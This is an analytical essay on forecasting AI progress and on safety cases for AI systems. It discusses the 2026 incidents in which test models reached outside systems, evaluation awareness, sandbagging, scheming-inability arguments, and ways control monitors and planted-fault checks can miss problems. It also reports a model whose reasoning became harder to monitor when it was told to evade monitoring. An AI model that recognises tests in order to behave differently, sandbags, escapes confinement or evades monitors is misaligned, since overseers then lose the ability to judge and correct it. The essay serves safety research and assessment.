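People can also be wrong about what AI can already do. In April 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, with length measured by the time a human expert would need. The record when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours from experts and 3.5 from superforecasters. Eighteen days after the survey opened, the research group METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview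 of Anthropic's model Mythos. That increase over the record was more than four-fifths of what the experts had expected by December. The model had existed before the survey opened, but METR had not yet published a measurement of it.

Using a system does not always correct such misjudgements. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are far better, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the trial still shows that people can be misled when they judge a system by how it feels to work with.

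Nobody can yet score forecasts of when AI will match people at everything, and we have little reason to trust the dates they give. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 such predictions in which experts' predictions were indistinguishable from non-experts'. In a large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years closer, to 2047, in one year. The surveyed researchers put full automation of all jobs at 2116. That date also depends on how quickly employers adopt machines, but this hardly justifies a 69-year gap. Changes in wording alone can move the answers by 10 to 15 years. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to prepare for a range of dates instead of choosing one, and the same advice suits anyone deciding how long a container will be strong enough.

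### Surprises in mathematics

The survey's most accurate forecast was for FrontierMath, which soon afterwards produced one of the clearest surprises. In July 2025 its maker, Epoch AI, added Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems. The best score at launch was about 5%, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI (September 2026). Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports 13% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a score of 97.6% in *GPT-6 Astra*.

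Few people had bet on this. Manifold's prediction market *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, for the end of 2026, at one point showed a 57% chance of a score between 60% and 80% and only a 4% chance of 90% or more.

The size of the rise is approximate because the last score comes from a revised set of problems. OpenAI also funded the benchmark and had seen 28 of the original 48 problems, but that access does not seem to explain the progress. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had seen and 55% of those it had not, and with so few problems, that difference could be due to chance.

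The Millennium Prize Problems are harder still. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for solving each of the seven, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a survey by the same forecasting institute, the median expert gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. One specialist wrote that current AI did not seem able to do this kind of creative work at all. Another expert cited the president of the Clay Institute, who had said that June that AI was very far from contributing anything serious to the problems.

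A year after that survey, OpenAI published a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours.

The forecasts were not quite as wrong as this makes them look. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute accepts the solution, and the Institute waits at least two years after publication. A forecast of "no" for 2027 will therefore turn out correct, although AI solved the problem in 2026. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he went as low as 2% for 2027 because of this rule. He gave 40% for 2030, twice the panel's median. An assessor who had read only the 2% would have learned very little about what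 he expected AI to be able to do.

Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring an AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the result. Seventeen forecasters gave a median date of December 2035.

### When a safety margin runs out early

In all these cases, people had foreseen that AI would gain these abilities in mathematics and computer security, but they were wrong about how quickly. Such an error can still invalidate a safety case, because many safety arguments depend on a margin between what a system can do and what it would need to be able to do to cause harm.

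The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the computer security tasks that AI can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

Suppose a developer judges a container adequate until this length has grown eightfold, or doubled three times. That would take 24 months at the first rate and about 14 at the second. A model that arrived seven months ahead of the second trend would cut this to about seven months. The developer would have to notice each of these changes in time, and AISI's estimate changed by almost half in three months.

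*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a June 2026 review by Epoch AI, combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit known software flaws. It found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some observers had thought the two models equal, partly because both had scored close to the maximum on several older tests. Assessors who use a test that is too easy can't see how far ahead the better model is, so they will underestimate the most capable systems.

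The review expressed less confidence that Mythos was much better at finding new flaws. After its release, reports of serious flaws in the software of 21 organisations rose to 142% above their 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, and raised four false alarms. A sudden rise in the number of flaws found by AI can therefore result from more searching as well as from a more capable model.

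### Why people misjudge what an AI will do

Benchmark forecasts concern predefined tasks, but harm may come from behaviour that nobody thought to ask about. Rane (2026) argues in a legal article, *The Foreseeability Paradox*, that people are badly placed to predict such behaviour.

People usually predict one another by imagining what the other person thinks and wants. This works fairly well because they have similar bodies and upbringings and often share a culture. They do the same with a chatbot, and since people who speak well usually have some common sense, they expect it from a chatbot that writes well. But an AI system learns from patterns in its training data, which may not be the ones its users have in mind. One system seemed excellent at recognising photographs of wolves until researchers found that it was recognising the snow in the background of most of them. More recently, an Anthropic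 model running an office vending machine stocked it with tungsten cubes, which Rane thinks no human in that job would have done.

Neither system was smarter than the people it surprised. Vinge's principle explains why people cannot predict a system that is better than they are, but the systems in Rane's examples were hard to predict just because they were different from people. An assessor therefore cannot assume that a system with modest abilities is predictable. A very capable system may be unpredictable for both reasons.

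People can foresee in general terms that an AI system will pick up biases from its data and sometimes behave strangely. Rane argues that developers can foresee more, because they have full access to the system, the computers to test it and the experience to know that it will surprise them. The paradox in Rane's title is that developers have little incentive to look for harms or to publish what they find. Rane therefore wants courts and regulators to judge each party by what it knew, or could have found out, about the system's tendencies.

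This is a good argument for holding developers responsible instead of their customers. It is less useful for confinement, because developers may know more than their customers and still not know enough. They learn what a system tends to do mainly by testing it, and tests can miss behavior that occurs only in conditions nobody tried.

### Barriers that people trusted

Cloud computing companies run many customers' programs on the same machines and rely on the processor to keep them apart. In 2018 researchers disclosed Meltdown and Spectre, two families of flaws that could let one program read another's data. They affected most processors then in use, including designs that had been sold for many years. The processors met their published specifications, but some of their time-saving techniques had side effects that the specifications did not cover.

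Lampson described this kind of leak in 1973, when he warned about features of a machine that nobody intended for communication. Engineers therefore knew about the category for 45 years before they learned how seriously it affected their processors. They could list "unintended side effects of the hardware" as a risk without knowing what in particular to fix.

In 2002, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a similar case, an evolved oscillator that worked as a radio. Any radio engineer could have said that a strip of metal can act as an aerial.

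In both cases the physics was long established, and people understood the explanation once they had it. They had failed to apply existing knowledge, so these are examples of ordinary uncontainability, not the strong kind.

A larger mistake about confinement concerned how companies would behave. The post *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff* recalls that early discussions of AI risk focused heavily on whether a superhuman system could escape and reach the internet. Its writer knew of nobody who had stressed the simpler possibility that companies would connect useful AI to the internet themselves, for profit, long before it was superhuman. A commenter replied that Sotala and Yampolskiy had discussed these incentives in 2015, and that Sotala had returned to them in 2018. Another reader complained that the 2018 discussion was in chapter 22 of a book.

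The complaint was a joke, but there is a real difficulty in saying that people could have foreseen something. If enough people write about the future, somebody will have predicted almost anything that happens. For a safety case, it matters whether the assessors knew of the prediction and took it seriously when they approved the system. The writer also admits that hindsight may make these developments look more obvious than they were.

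### The escapes of 2026

TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed in the summer of 2026 that models under test had reached other organisations' systems outside the test environment. People have drawn opposite conclusions from this about human foresight.

On one reading, these were ordinary mistakes. Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access because someone had misconfigured the test environment. An internet connection is one of the first escape routes anyone would list, so the confinement argument's list of routes was good enough. Its second premise was false because nobody had blocked a route that everyone knew about. O'Brien (2026) takes this view in *Have we crossed the AI Rubicon?*, blaming flaws in the evaluations rather than rogue models. If that is right, the remedy is careful engineering, which does not require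 anyone to understand a more capable system.

The other reading starts from OpenAI's case, in which the models did better than the testers had expected. Nathaniel Jones of the security company Darktrace told TechRadar that the models had a legitimate goal and found "an unexpected route to the answers". He also warned that a sequence of AI actions can do harm even when each action looks acceptable.

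People can understand every step a system can take and still not foresee its plan, because there are so many ways to combine the steps. With 50 kinds of step, there are 50<sup>5</sup>, or about 312 million, sequences of five steps, which is more than any team can read. The team can look for steps that every harmful sequence needs and block those, but it then has to show that no harmful sequence can work without them.

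Even so, investigators could describe each incident afterwards, and none of the public accounts mentions a strategy that people could not understand. The incidents are therefore evidence that capable systems find routes their testers did not expect, but not that they use strategies beyond human understanding. The incidents do not rule out such strategies in later systems, because the models involved were not far beyond human experts, and people are more likely to notice and report an escape they can explain.

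The two readings are also more compatible than they sound, because ordinary mistakes are more dangerous when the system is more capable. Suppose a test environment has 1,000 settings, and each independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong in a way that makes escape possible. The chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%, whatever system is inside. If the system finds and uses 1% of such errors, the chance of an escape is about 1%. If it finds and uses 90% of them, the chance is about 59%. The engineers are equally careful in both cases, and they could have learned very little about the stronger system from a long record of safe tests with weaker ones.

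Someone could have foreseen each of the 1,000 errors, and a checklist would catch many of them. This is less reassuring than it seems, because the developer has to get every setting right to keep the system confined.

### Tests that a model recognises

After the incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a very hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. Without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is a large improvement in behaviour that had caused real harm. But the test is limited as a forecast of what GPT-6 Astra will do elsewhere, because it covers a problem that people had already discovered and because a model might behave well when it recognises that it is being tested.

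Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. It can make forecasts from tests unreliable, because they assume that a system's behaviour in a test is representative of its behaviour in use. Similarly, if a driver slows down whenever he sees a police car, the police can measure his speed accurately without learning how fast he usually drives.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations, but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will misbehave in 10% of the rest, and the testers will see a rate of 1%. If it recognises every test, they will see no misbehaviour.

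Running more tests does not solve this problem. If a model passes 300 independent and realistic tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1%. But if it behaved well in 270 of them only because it recognised a test, the other 30 give 95% confidence that the rate is below about 10%, rather than 1%, and testers usually don't know which 30 those were.

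A model that notices it is being tested may look safer than it is, look more dangerous than it is, or behave exactly as it would have anyway. Testers cannot tell from the score alone which of these happened. A model that believes everything around it is part of an exercise may take risks that it would avoid if it thought the consequences were real, which would lead testers to overestimate the danger in ordinary use. It could also do real damage during the test if the exercise turned out to be connected to the outside world.

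Testers can look for signs of suspicion in the reasoning a model writes as it works, but this may be getting harder. In tests where the model was told to evade monitoring, OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The company attributes this to the model's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. The model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needed for complex tasks, so monitoring that reasoning remains somewhat useful for now.

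Models are likely to get better at recognising tests as they become more capable. Forecasts based on behaviour could then become less reliable for the systems people most need to forecast. A limit that the container enforces, such as one bit a day, does not have this weakness.

### Checking what nobody foresaw

Nobody had to foresee the Navier–Stokes proof to know that it was right, because it is in a form that a computer program such as Lean can check. The program confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This check doesn't depend on why a step is useful or where the argument is going. People still have to make sure that the statement being proved is the one they intended, but that statement is much shorter than the proof.

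The capability gap does little harm to trust here. A mathematician who could never have found the proof, and might need months to follow it, can be as confident in the result as if it were her own. The same kind of check for a container would be very useful.

A small example shows part of the difficulty. You can check that 8,051 is 83 × 97 with one multiplication, even if you would never have thought of trying 83. But no single multiplication can confirm that 8,053 is prime, because you have to rule out every possible factor. In arithmetic this is manageable, since it is enough to try the 24 prime numbers up to 89.

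A single working escape proves that a container has a way out, just as the factors 83 and 97 prove that 8,051 is not prime. Claiming that no way out exists is like claiming that 8,053 is prime, except that the assessor has no rule of arithmetic for deciding when she can stop looking. The proof assistant Lean can check a claim about every possible case if someone writes a proof of it, and AI may soon write many such proofs about containers. But as with any formal verification, the proof covers only the effects included in its description of the container. Engineers can't choose how their hardware behaves the way mathematicians choose axioms. They have to discover it, which can take a long time, as the processor vulnerabilities Meltdown and Spectre show.

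Mistakes also do less harm in mathematics. If Lean rejects a proof, mathematicians lose some time and can ask for another. Thousands of AI agents can produce wrong proofs without hurting anyone. But a container for an AI system may get only one serious test, and if it fails, the system may already have done harm or copied itself elsewhere.

Designers could still use a proof checker as part of a container. The confined system writes a proof of a statement that people have chosen, and the checker outputs only "proved" or "not proved". People then get a reliable answer to a hard question, and the system has no chance to persuade them of anything. But they don't see the proof itself, which is often what mathematicians most want, and they have to trust that the checker has no flaw the system could exploit. The arrangement also works only for questions that have such a checker, and there is none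 for whether a new drug is safe or whether a piece of advice is wise to follow.

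## What reviews of real and trial safety cases found

No proof checker can certify that an AI system is harmless, so developers mostly test what the system can do and base their safety arguments on the results. In 2026, reviewers critically examined one such argument, and a small team then tried to build its own safety case on it.

### Why a failed test does not set a ceiling

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that tests set a lower bound on what an AI model can do, but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task certainly has the ability. If it fails, it may still have the ability, just as a high jumper who knocks the bar off at 1.90 metres may be able to clear it with a better coach or a stronger reason to try. According to the paper, nobody has a principled way to tell whether the testers got the best performance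 out of the model.

In one of their examples, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of a certain type in a standard test. Another team gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around it), and it exploited 71% of them on the first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. Treating the 5% as an upper limit would have underestimated the model's success rate by a factor of 20.

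This is a serious problem for an inability argument. In Clymer and colleagues' template, the red team turns its list of harmful strategies into proxy tasks, chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out the strategies. Developers then train the model further on examples of people doing the tasks well (fine-tuning) and check that it still fails. Clymer and colleagues count failure after this training as strong evidence of inability, but only for strategies that the training examples represent. Barnett and Thiergart point out that people cannot supply examples of an attack nobody has invented. Fine-tuning therefore cannot show whether a model could carry out such an attack.

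They go too far if they mean that failed tests count for almost nothing, because a margin as wide as GPT-2's is still reassuring. But test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do, which becomes a problem when the margin is thin. The developer then has to show that better tools, more training and more effort together could not close the gap between the test results and the capability the harm requires. The jump from 5% to 100% suggests that this gap may have to be large.

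How well testers must draw out a model's abilities also depends on who would use them. To rule out misuse, testers only need to get better performance out of the model than likely attackers could. But a misaligned system acting for itself might use abilities that no human knew how to draw out. It might also sandbag, or deliberately do badly on a test.

### DeepMind's argument that its model could not scheme

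In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* sets out the argument, which in outline is:

1. To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness.
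2. The model lacks at least one of these.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Stealth here means acting without overseers noticing. Situational awareness means that a system has information about itself and its surroundings, such as how people monitor it, and can use that information.

The argument is valid, and its first premise is a completeness claim that doesn't require a list of every route to the harm. The premise is that all routes require the same two abilities. If so, lacking either ability would block even routes nobody has thought of. But the premise is false if even one route requires only one of the abilities, or neither.

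DeepMind defended the stealth requirement by comparing AI with employees. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging the company, so an AI under similar oversight would need similar skill. The safety case labelled its support for this step "threat modelling and examples". The six reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, found that it contained neither and called the support an intuitive analogy.

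They also offered counterexamples in which stealth wasn't needed because ordinary checks failed to stop faulty code. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

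These examples are weaker objections to a claim about scheming than they look, because nobody was scheming. The reviewers also set the threshold for severe harm at $1 billion, since DeepMind had not defined the term, and Knight Capital lost less than that. But DeepMind's headline claim was broader than its argument. It was that the model could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned, with no mention of scheming. The accidents also show how much damage one approved change can do, and a schemer might need only enough stealth to get one bad change approved.

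A model's surroundings can also make up for abilities it lacks. It does not have to work out where it is running if its instructions include that information. A series of steps may do harm even though each one looks harmless, so the model need not be good at hiding what it is doing. The reviewers sketched the whole system that a company would deploy, which had eleven components, including memory, tools, monitors and the people in charge. DeepMind's tests mainly covered one of these, the language model.

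The second premise depended on those tests. Nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness checked much the same thing: whether the model noticed it had to change a configuration file to finish its task. The reviewers therefore counted the eleven as about three. They thought two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support. They concluded that the results were moderate evidence that the model did badly at these tasks, but only weak evidence that it lacked the abilities that would matter in use. DeepMind had acknowledged sandbagging as a limitation but gave no argument to rule it out. Sandbagging is a particular problem for tests of situational awareness, because a model with that awareness may be able to recognise the test and hide the ability.

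The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a real deployment decision, although they could not tell whether DeepMind had used it for one or had published it as research. They set out to find flaws in the argument and did not try to show that harm was likely. They praised DeepMind for publishing a clear argument that outsiders could challenge, and attributed its gaps to the state of the field.

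DeepMind had already noted ten of the twenty defeaters in the reviewers' list but had not resolved them. The six reviewers, outsiders with little inside information, added the other ten. That is a good reason to commission outside reviews, and a reason to expect that another six reviewers would find more defeaters.

### When human ability is the wrong yardstick

Any Olympic athlete can jump higher than a squirrel, but a squirrel can climb over a three-metre fence. A fence owner who tested only how high the squirrel could jump would conclude that it was much less of a threat than a human.

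DeepMind's comparison of AI with employees may understate the risk. DeepMind noted that a model with coding or security skills beyond human comprehension might do harm without much stealth, and that AI may act faster than its overseers or get more opportunities than a person would. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues recorded a more general objection when they tried to reuse the safety case, which is that an AI may have strategies with no human analogue.

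A stricter threshold does not solve this, because the test measures the wrong thing. Even if the squirrel had to jump less well than a toddler to pass, it would still climb over the fence. Barrett and colleagues say there is no alternative threshold. They class the defeater as structural for the inability argument, though they think relying on controls makes it less damaging to a safety case as a whole.

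The change does help, much as a roof over the enclosure would stop both the athlete and the squirrel, provided that neither can dig.

### A trial with a fictional robot company

Barrett and colleagues found the defeater in a role-play about an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots share a workspace with people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write robot software faster. For twelve weeks, four participants played the experts who write the safety case and the managers who have to rely on it.

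Barrett and colleagues began with a decision about general use of the agent throughout RobotCorp. They looked at whether DeepMind's case could serve as a ready-made component, much as a carmaker uses a supplier's safety documents for a brake sensor. It could not, because DeepMind's claim covered use inside Google under Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model. They argue that DeepMind had really written a control argument and called it an inability argument. DeepMind's case also used the wrong scale of harm for RobotCorp, which could not accept a single death or a loss above $10 million, and it still had unresolved defeaters.

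The team therefore narrowed the decision. Only product developers would use the agent, which kept it away from the safety team, whose systems have to catch its errors. The team then postponed the decision to deploy and considered only whether to pay for the controls and evidence that decision would need. RobotCorp could reverse a choice to fund this work, so it could choose sensibly while knowing much less.

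Their draft claims that the agent has less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm over three months. It allows half of this risk for human malice, a quarter for mistakes and a quarter for scheming. The team did not derive the 1 in 10,000 figure from anything and had not yet gathered evidence for the new controls.

The draft also has to include the claim that RobotCorp has identified all the remaining risks. The team doubted this claim because continued use of the agent may change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. They rated the doubt as severe and wrote that neither more evidence nor better arguments could resolve it. The doubt arose even for one narrow use in one imaginary company, and it does not depend on the agent being more intelligent than people.

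Some gaps were easier to find. When the team compared its draft with UK government guidance on employees who turn against their employers, it found that the draft ignored the influence an AI might have over staff. Borrowing a list from a related field is an easy way to improve one's own, but a list about human insiders will not include strategies that only an AI would use.

Nobody built RobotCorp's controls, so the trial cannot show that they would work. It is better evidence about where a careful team gets stuck.

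### Four regimes

Barrett and colleagues sort systems into four regimes by how far people can check claims about a system in time to use those claims. They place RobotCorp's planned system among those that do not exist yet but are of a known kind, and the superintelligence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* among those without precedent. The other AI examples below follow from their definitions.

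| Regime | What a safety argument can use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The system exists and people can test it directly | Measurements of the system itself | A simple device that passes one answer a day |
| 2. The system exists but nobody can test it exhaustively | Tests, plus theory to cover untested conditions | Today's language models |
| 3. The system does not exist yet but is of a known kind | Predecessors, tested components, established theory | The next version of a current model |
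| 4. The system has no precedent | Analogy, history and theoretical argument | A superintelligence |

Optimists and pessimists disagree about whether a more capable model is a known kind of system or something unprecedented. A developer can point out that its next model has the same design as the last one, with more training. A pessimist can answer that a model that plans better than any human is a new kind of system, however familiar its design. Running the model might settle the disagreement, but the safety case is needed before the model runs.

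The regimes also leave out the capability gap and evaluation awareness, and either can make a language model harder to check than its place in the table implies.

Barrett and colleagues think that good design can let people check more of a system. RobotCorp's team did this by surrounding an unfamiliar agent with more familiar engineering. In the best case, people would put an unprecedented agent inside a container simple enough to test directly.

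### Designs that ask less of foresight

RobotCorp's team accepted that nobody could list every way a coding agent might misbehave, so it argued for capping the severity of the outcome instead. Physical limits that no software can override will hold whether the code is bad by accident or by design. For example, a 10-kilogram robot arm that cannot move faster than a quarter of a metre a second has at most about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy, roughly what an apple has after falling 30 centimetres.

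Designers still have to limit the right quantity. A slow robot arm can crush a hand against a bench if its motor keeps pushing, and in a biology laboratory it can tip over a dangerous flask at any speed. Engineers can list most of the ways a robot arm can hurt someone, but there is no equally obvious quantity to limit for an agent that writes emails or moves money.

Some of RobotCorp's controls do not depend on measured capability. Its reviewers and checking tools examine the code the agent writes, so they work the same way whether or not the agent sandbagged in an earlier test. Luuk's authorisation steps have a similar advantage because they delay weak and strong systems alike.

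RobotCorp would measure these checks by planting faults and counting how many they catch. The draft assumes an adversary that codes at least as well as the company's best reviewer and knows the whole review process. But people choose which faults to plant. Suppose the checks catch 99% of the planted faults, but a tenth of the agent's real faults are of a kind that nobody thought to plant and the checks always miss. The checks would then catch 0.9 × 99%, or about 89%, of the agent's faults and miss about 11%, compared with the 1% measured in the test. If the agent can choose which kind of fault to write, the checks could catch far fewer.

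RobotCorp's layers include physical limits on the robot and a code review with several parts. Barrett and colleagues list whether these parts share a way of failing as an open and severe doubt, and they propose to measure it. Suppose two tools each miss 10 of 200 planted faults. If they fail independently, they should both miss the same fault only about 0.5 times on average (200 × 0.05 × 0.05). If they have six misses in common, they are not independent. This test is useful, but it finds only the blind spots that the planted faults happen to hit.

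The layers can also be less independent if the agent helped write the tools that check its work, because those tools may miss the same problems the agent misses. RobotCorp's draft therefore counts only tools the agent did not work on. As AI writes more of the world's software, companies may find it hard to show that such tools exist.

A short claim period reduces how far ahead assessors have to look. RobotCorp's claim lasts three months and applies to one version of the model with fixed scaffolding and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may only propose code until the company has tested it again. But the robots may run the agent's code for years after the three months end, and suspending the agent doesn't remove code already installed. In the draft, audits, recalls and the physical limits reduce this risk but don't eliminate it. The risk also adds up over repeated periods. If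 it is 1 in 10,000 for each three-month period, it comes to about 1 in 250 over ten years.

Some surprises are possible even within three months. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model may pick up missing skills from what it reads while it works, so its abilities can grow without a change of version. Short periods also leave little time for scrutiny. DeepMind meant its case to cover the model's immediate successors for four months, but the external reviewers needed three months for one round of comments.

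Developers can also increase capability in small steps and test after each one for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds on this principle. If a model stays below the threshold, the company assumes that any model it develops before the next round of tests will stay below the dangerous level.

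Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can guarantee that a precursor ability will appear before the dangerous one, or how large the gap between them will be. Suppose the dangerous ability arrives after its precursor by half the step between tests. If nobody knows where in the step either will fall, there is a 50% chance that no test comes between them. Smaller steps improve the odds, but they do not help if one breakthrough produces both abilities at once. Better scaffolding can also produce both at once in a model that has already passed its tests. For a misaligned system, training or internal use may itself be dangerous, so a test after the step could come too late.

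### Can anyone make a high-assurance case?

A high-assurance safety case would show that the chance of catastrophe is very low, which is much harder than showing that reviewers found no serious problem. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% per deployment period as an example limit. Suppose that, after every available test, a developer still gives a 5% chance that its model is scheming, and that a scheming model would cause a catastrophe unless the controls stopped it. To stay within the 0.1% limit, the controls can fail at most 2% of the time, because 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.001. The developer has to justify that 2% for a system that may be better than its red team at finding ways around the controls. The calculation with seven components showed how much confidence each step of such an argument would need.

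Pessimists doubt that testing can ever provide this. DeepMind's reviewers point out that safety cases for systems that could cause severe harm typically have to show failure rates of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do so by testing a black box alone. Showing such a rate with 95% confidence would take about three billion tests without a failure. For software, the difficulty is keeping the tests independent and realistic when a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Running enough of them is feasible, since a developer that ran 10,000 a second would finish in three and a half days.

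Barnett and Thiergart think more thorough testing cannot overcome the problem as long as people judge AI by its behaviour. Their argument does not rule out other kinds of evidence, such as proofs about a container or, if anyone finds one, a reliable way to read a large network's goals.

Barrett and colleagues provide the best grounds for hope. Licensing authorities in other industries routinely make decisions about dangerous systems before anyone has built them, using evidence from predecessors, components and mature theory. Aviation has become very reliable, though only after enormous investment in theory, layered design and safety culture. A developer that cannot justify its first design can change the design or ask for permission to do less.

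The comparison is encouraging about what institutions can learn to do, but less so about AI that people do not trust, because such an AI, unlike an aeroplane, could look for gaps in its own safety case. Barrett and colleagues think that inability arguments will probably stop working for the most capable systems, and cite one of the 2026 incidents. They think developers will then have to rely on control or on showing that the AI is aligned.

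Clymer and colleagues took a position between these in 2024. They rated arguments on practicality, potential strength and how well they would work for very powerful systems. No argument received full marks on all three, and they expected strong arguments for very powerful systems to require research advances. The last of their four kinds of argument, deferring to AI advisers, would spare people from making the list themselves. But people would first have to show that the advisers were trustworthy, using much the same evidence that pessimists find inadequate.

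### When control arguments expire

A control argument stops working when the system can find strategies that the red team cannot. Google DeepMind tried to mark that point in its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. In version 2.0, the company set two levels of "instrumental reasoning", roughly the ability to reason about how to undermine human control. A model at the lower level might undermine control if nobody took precautions, so the company would monitor it automatically. At the higher level, this monitoring would no longer be adequate. Google DeepMind (2025) wrote in its announcement that it did not expect the monitoring to remain sufficient as models improved.

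Later that year, Google DeepMind (2025) described this approach as exploratory and added protocols for models that might interfere with people's ability to direct or shut them down. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, still starts by identifying levels of capability. A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, reports that the new version merges misalignment with the risks of AI that does AI research. It describes the update as an improvement but criticizes the framework for relying on the company's own judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

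Google has also begun to address some of the gaps that reviewers found in its 2025 case. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on AI control, and the report's assessment of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) states its completeness claim openly. "Threat modeling is sufficient" is the seventh of eight numbered claims in its argument about misaligned models in high-stakes settings, and numbering it separately makes it easier to challenge. Anthropic argues that undetected severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, but considers it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment existed. It also lists as limitations that models may have stronger covert abilities than it believes and that abilities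 may change suddenly with scale, either of which could invalidate a control argument without warning.

The same report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model, of the risk assessment. A capable model may well notice gaps that people miss. But Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case explain how much an AI's contributions count as evidence when the AI can take part in its own safety assessment.

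The policies also change quickly. Anthropic calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary, and three new versions took effect in the ten weeks to 8 July 2026. Frequent revision lets a company respond to surprises, but it also means the company can change the conditions for renewing a safety case while the case is in force.

Monitoring may stop working for a reason other than a model's general ability. Some monitors read the reasoning that a model writes as it works, and this reasoning may become less transparent. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026), by Google DeepMind's alignment team, describes research that helps companies keep the reasoning transparent for longer. The team values the extra time partly because it helps people develop better control monitors. A safety case that uses such a monitor therefore has to show both that the reasoning is still informative and that the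 monitor catches problems that appear in it.

An expiry point based on capability is also weak because the developer has to test a model to know it has reached that point, and tests give only lower bounds on what the model can do. The developer also has no record of many similar models from which to predict when the next one will reach it. That model might become too capable for its monitor before any test shows this.
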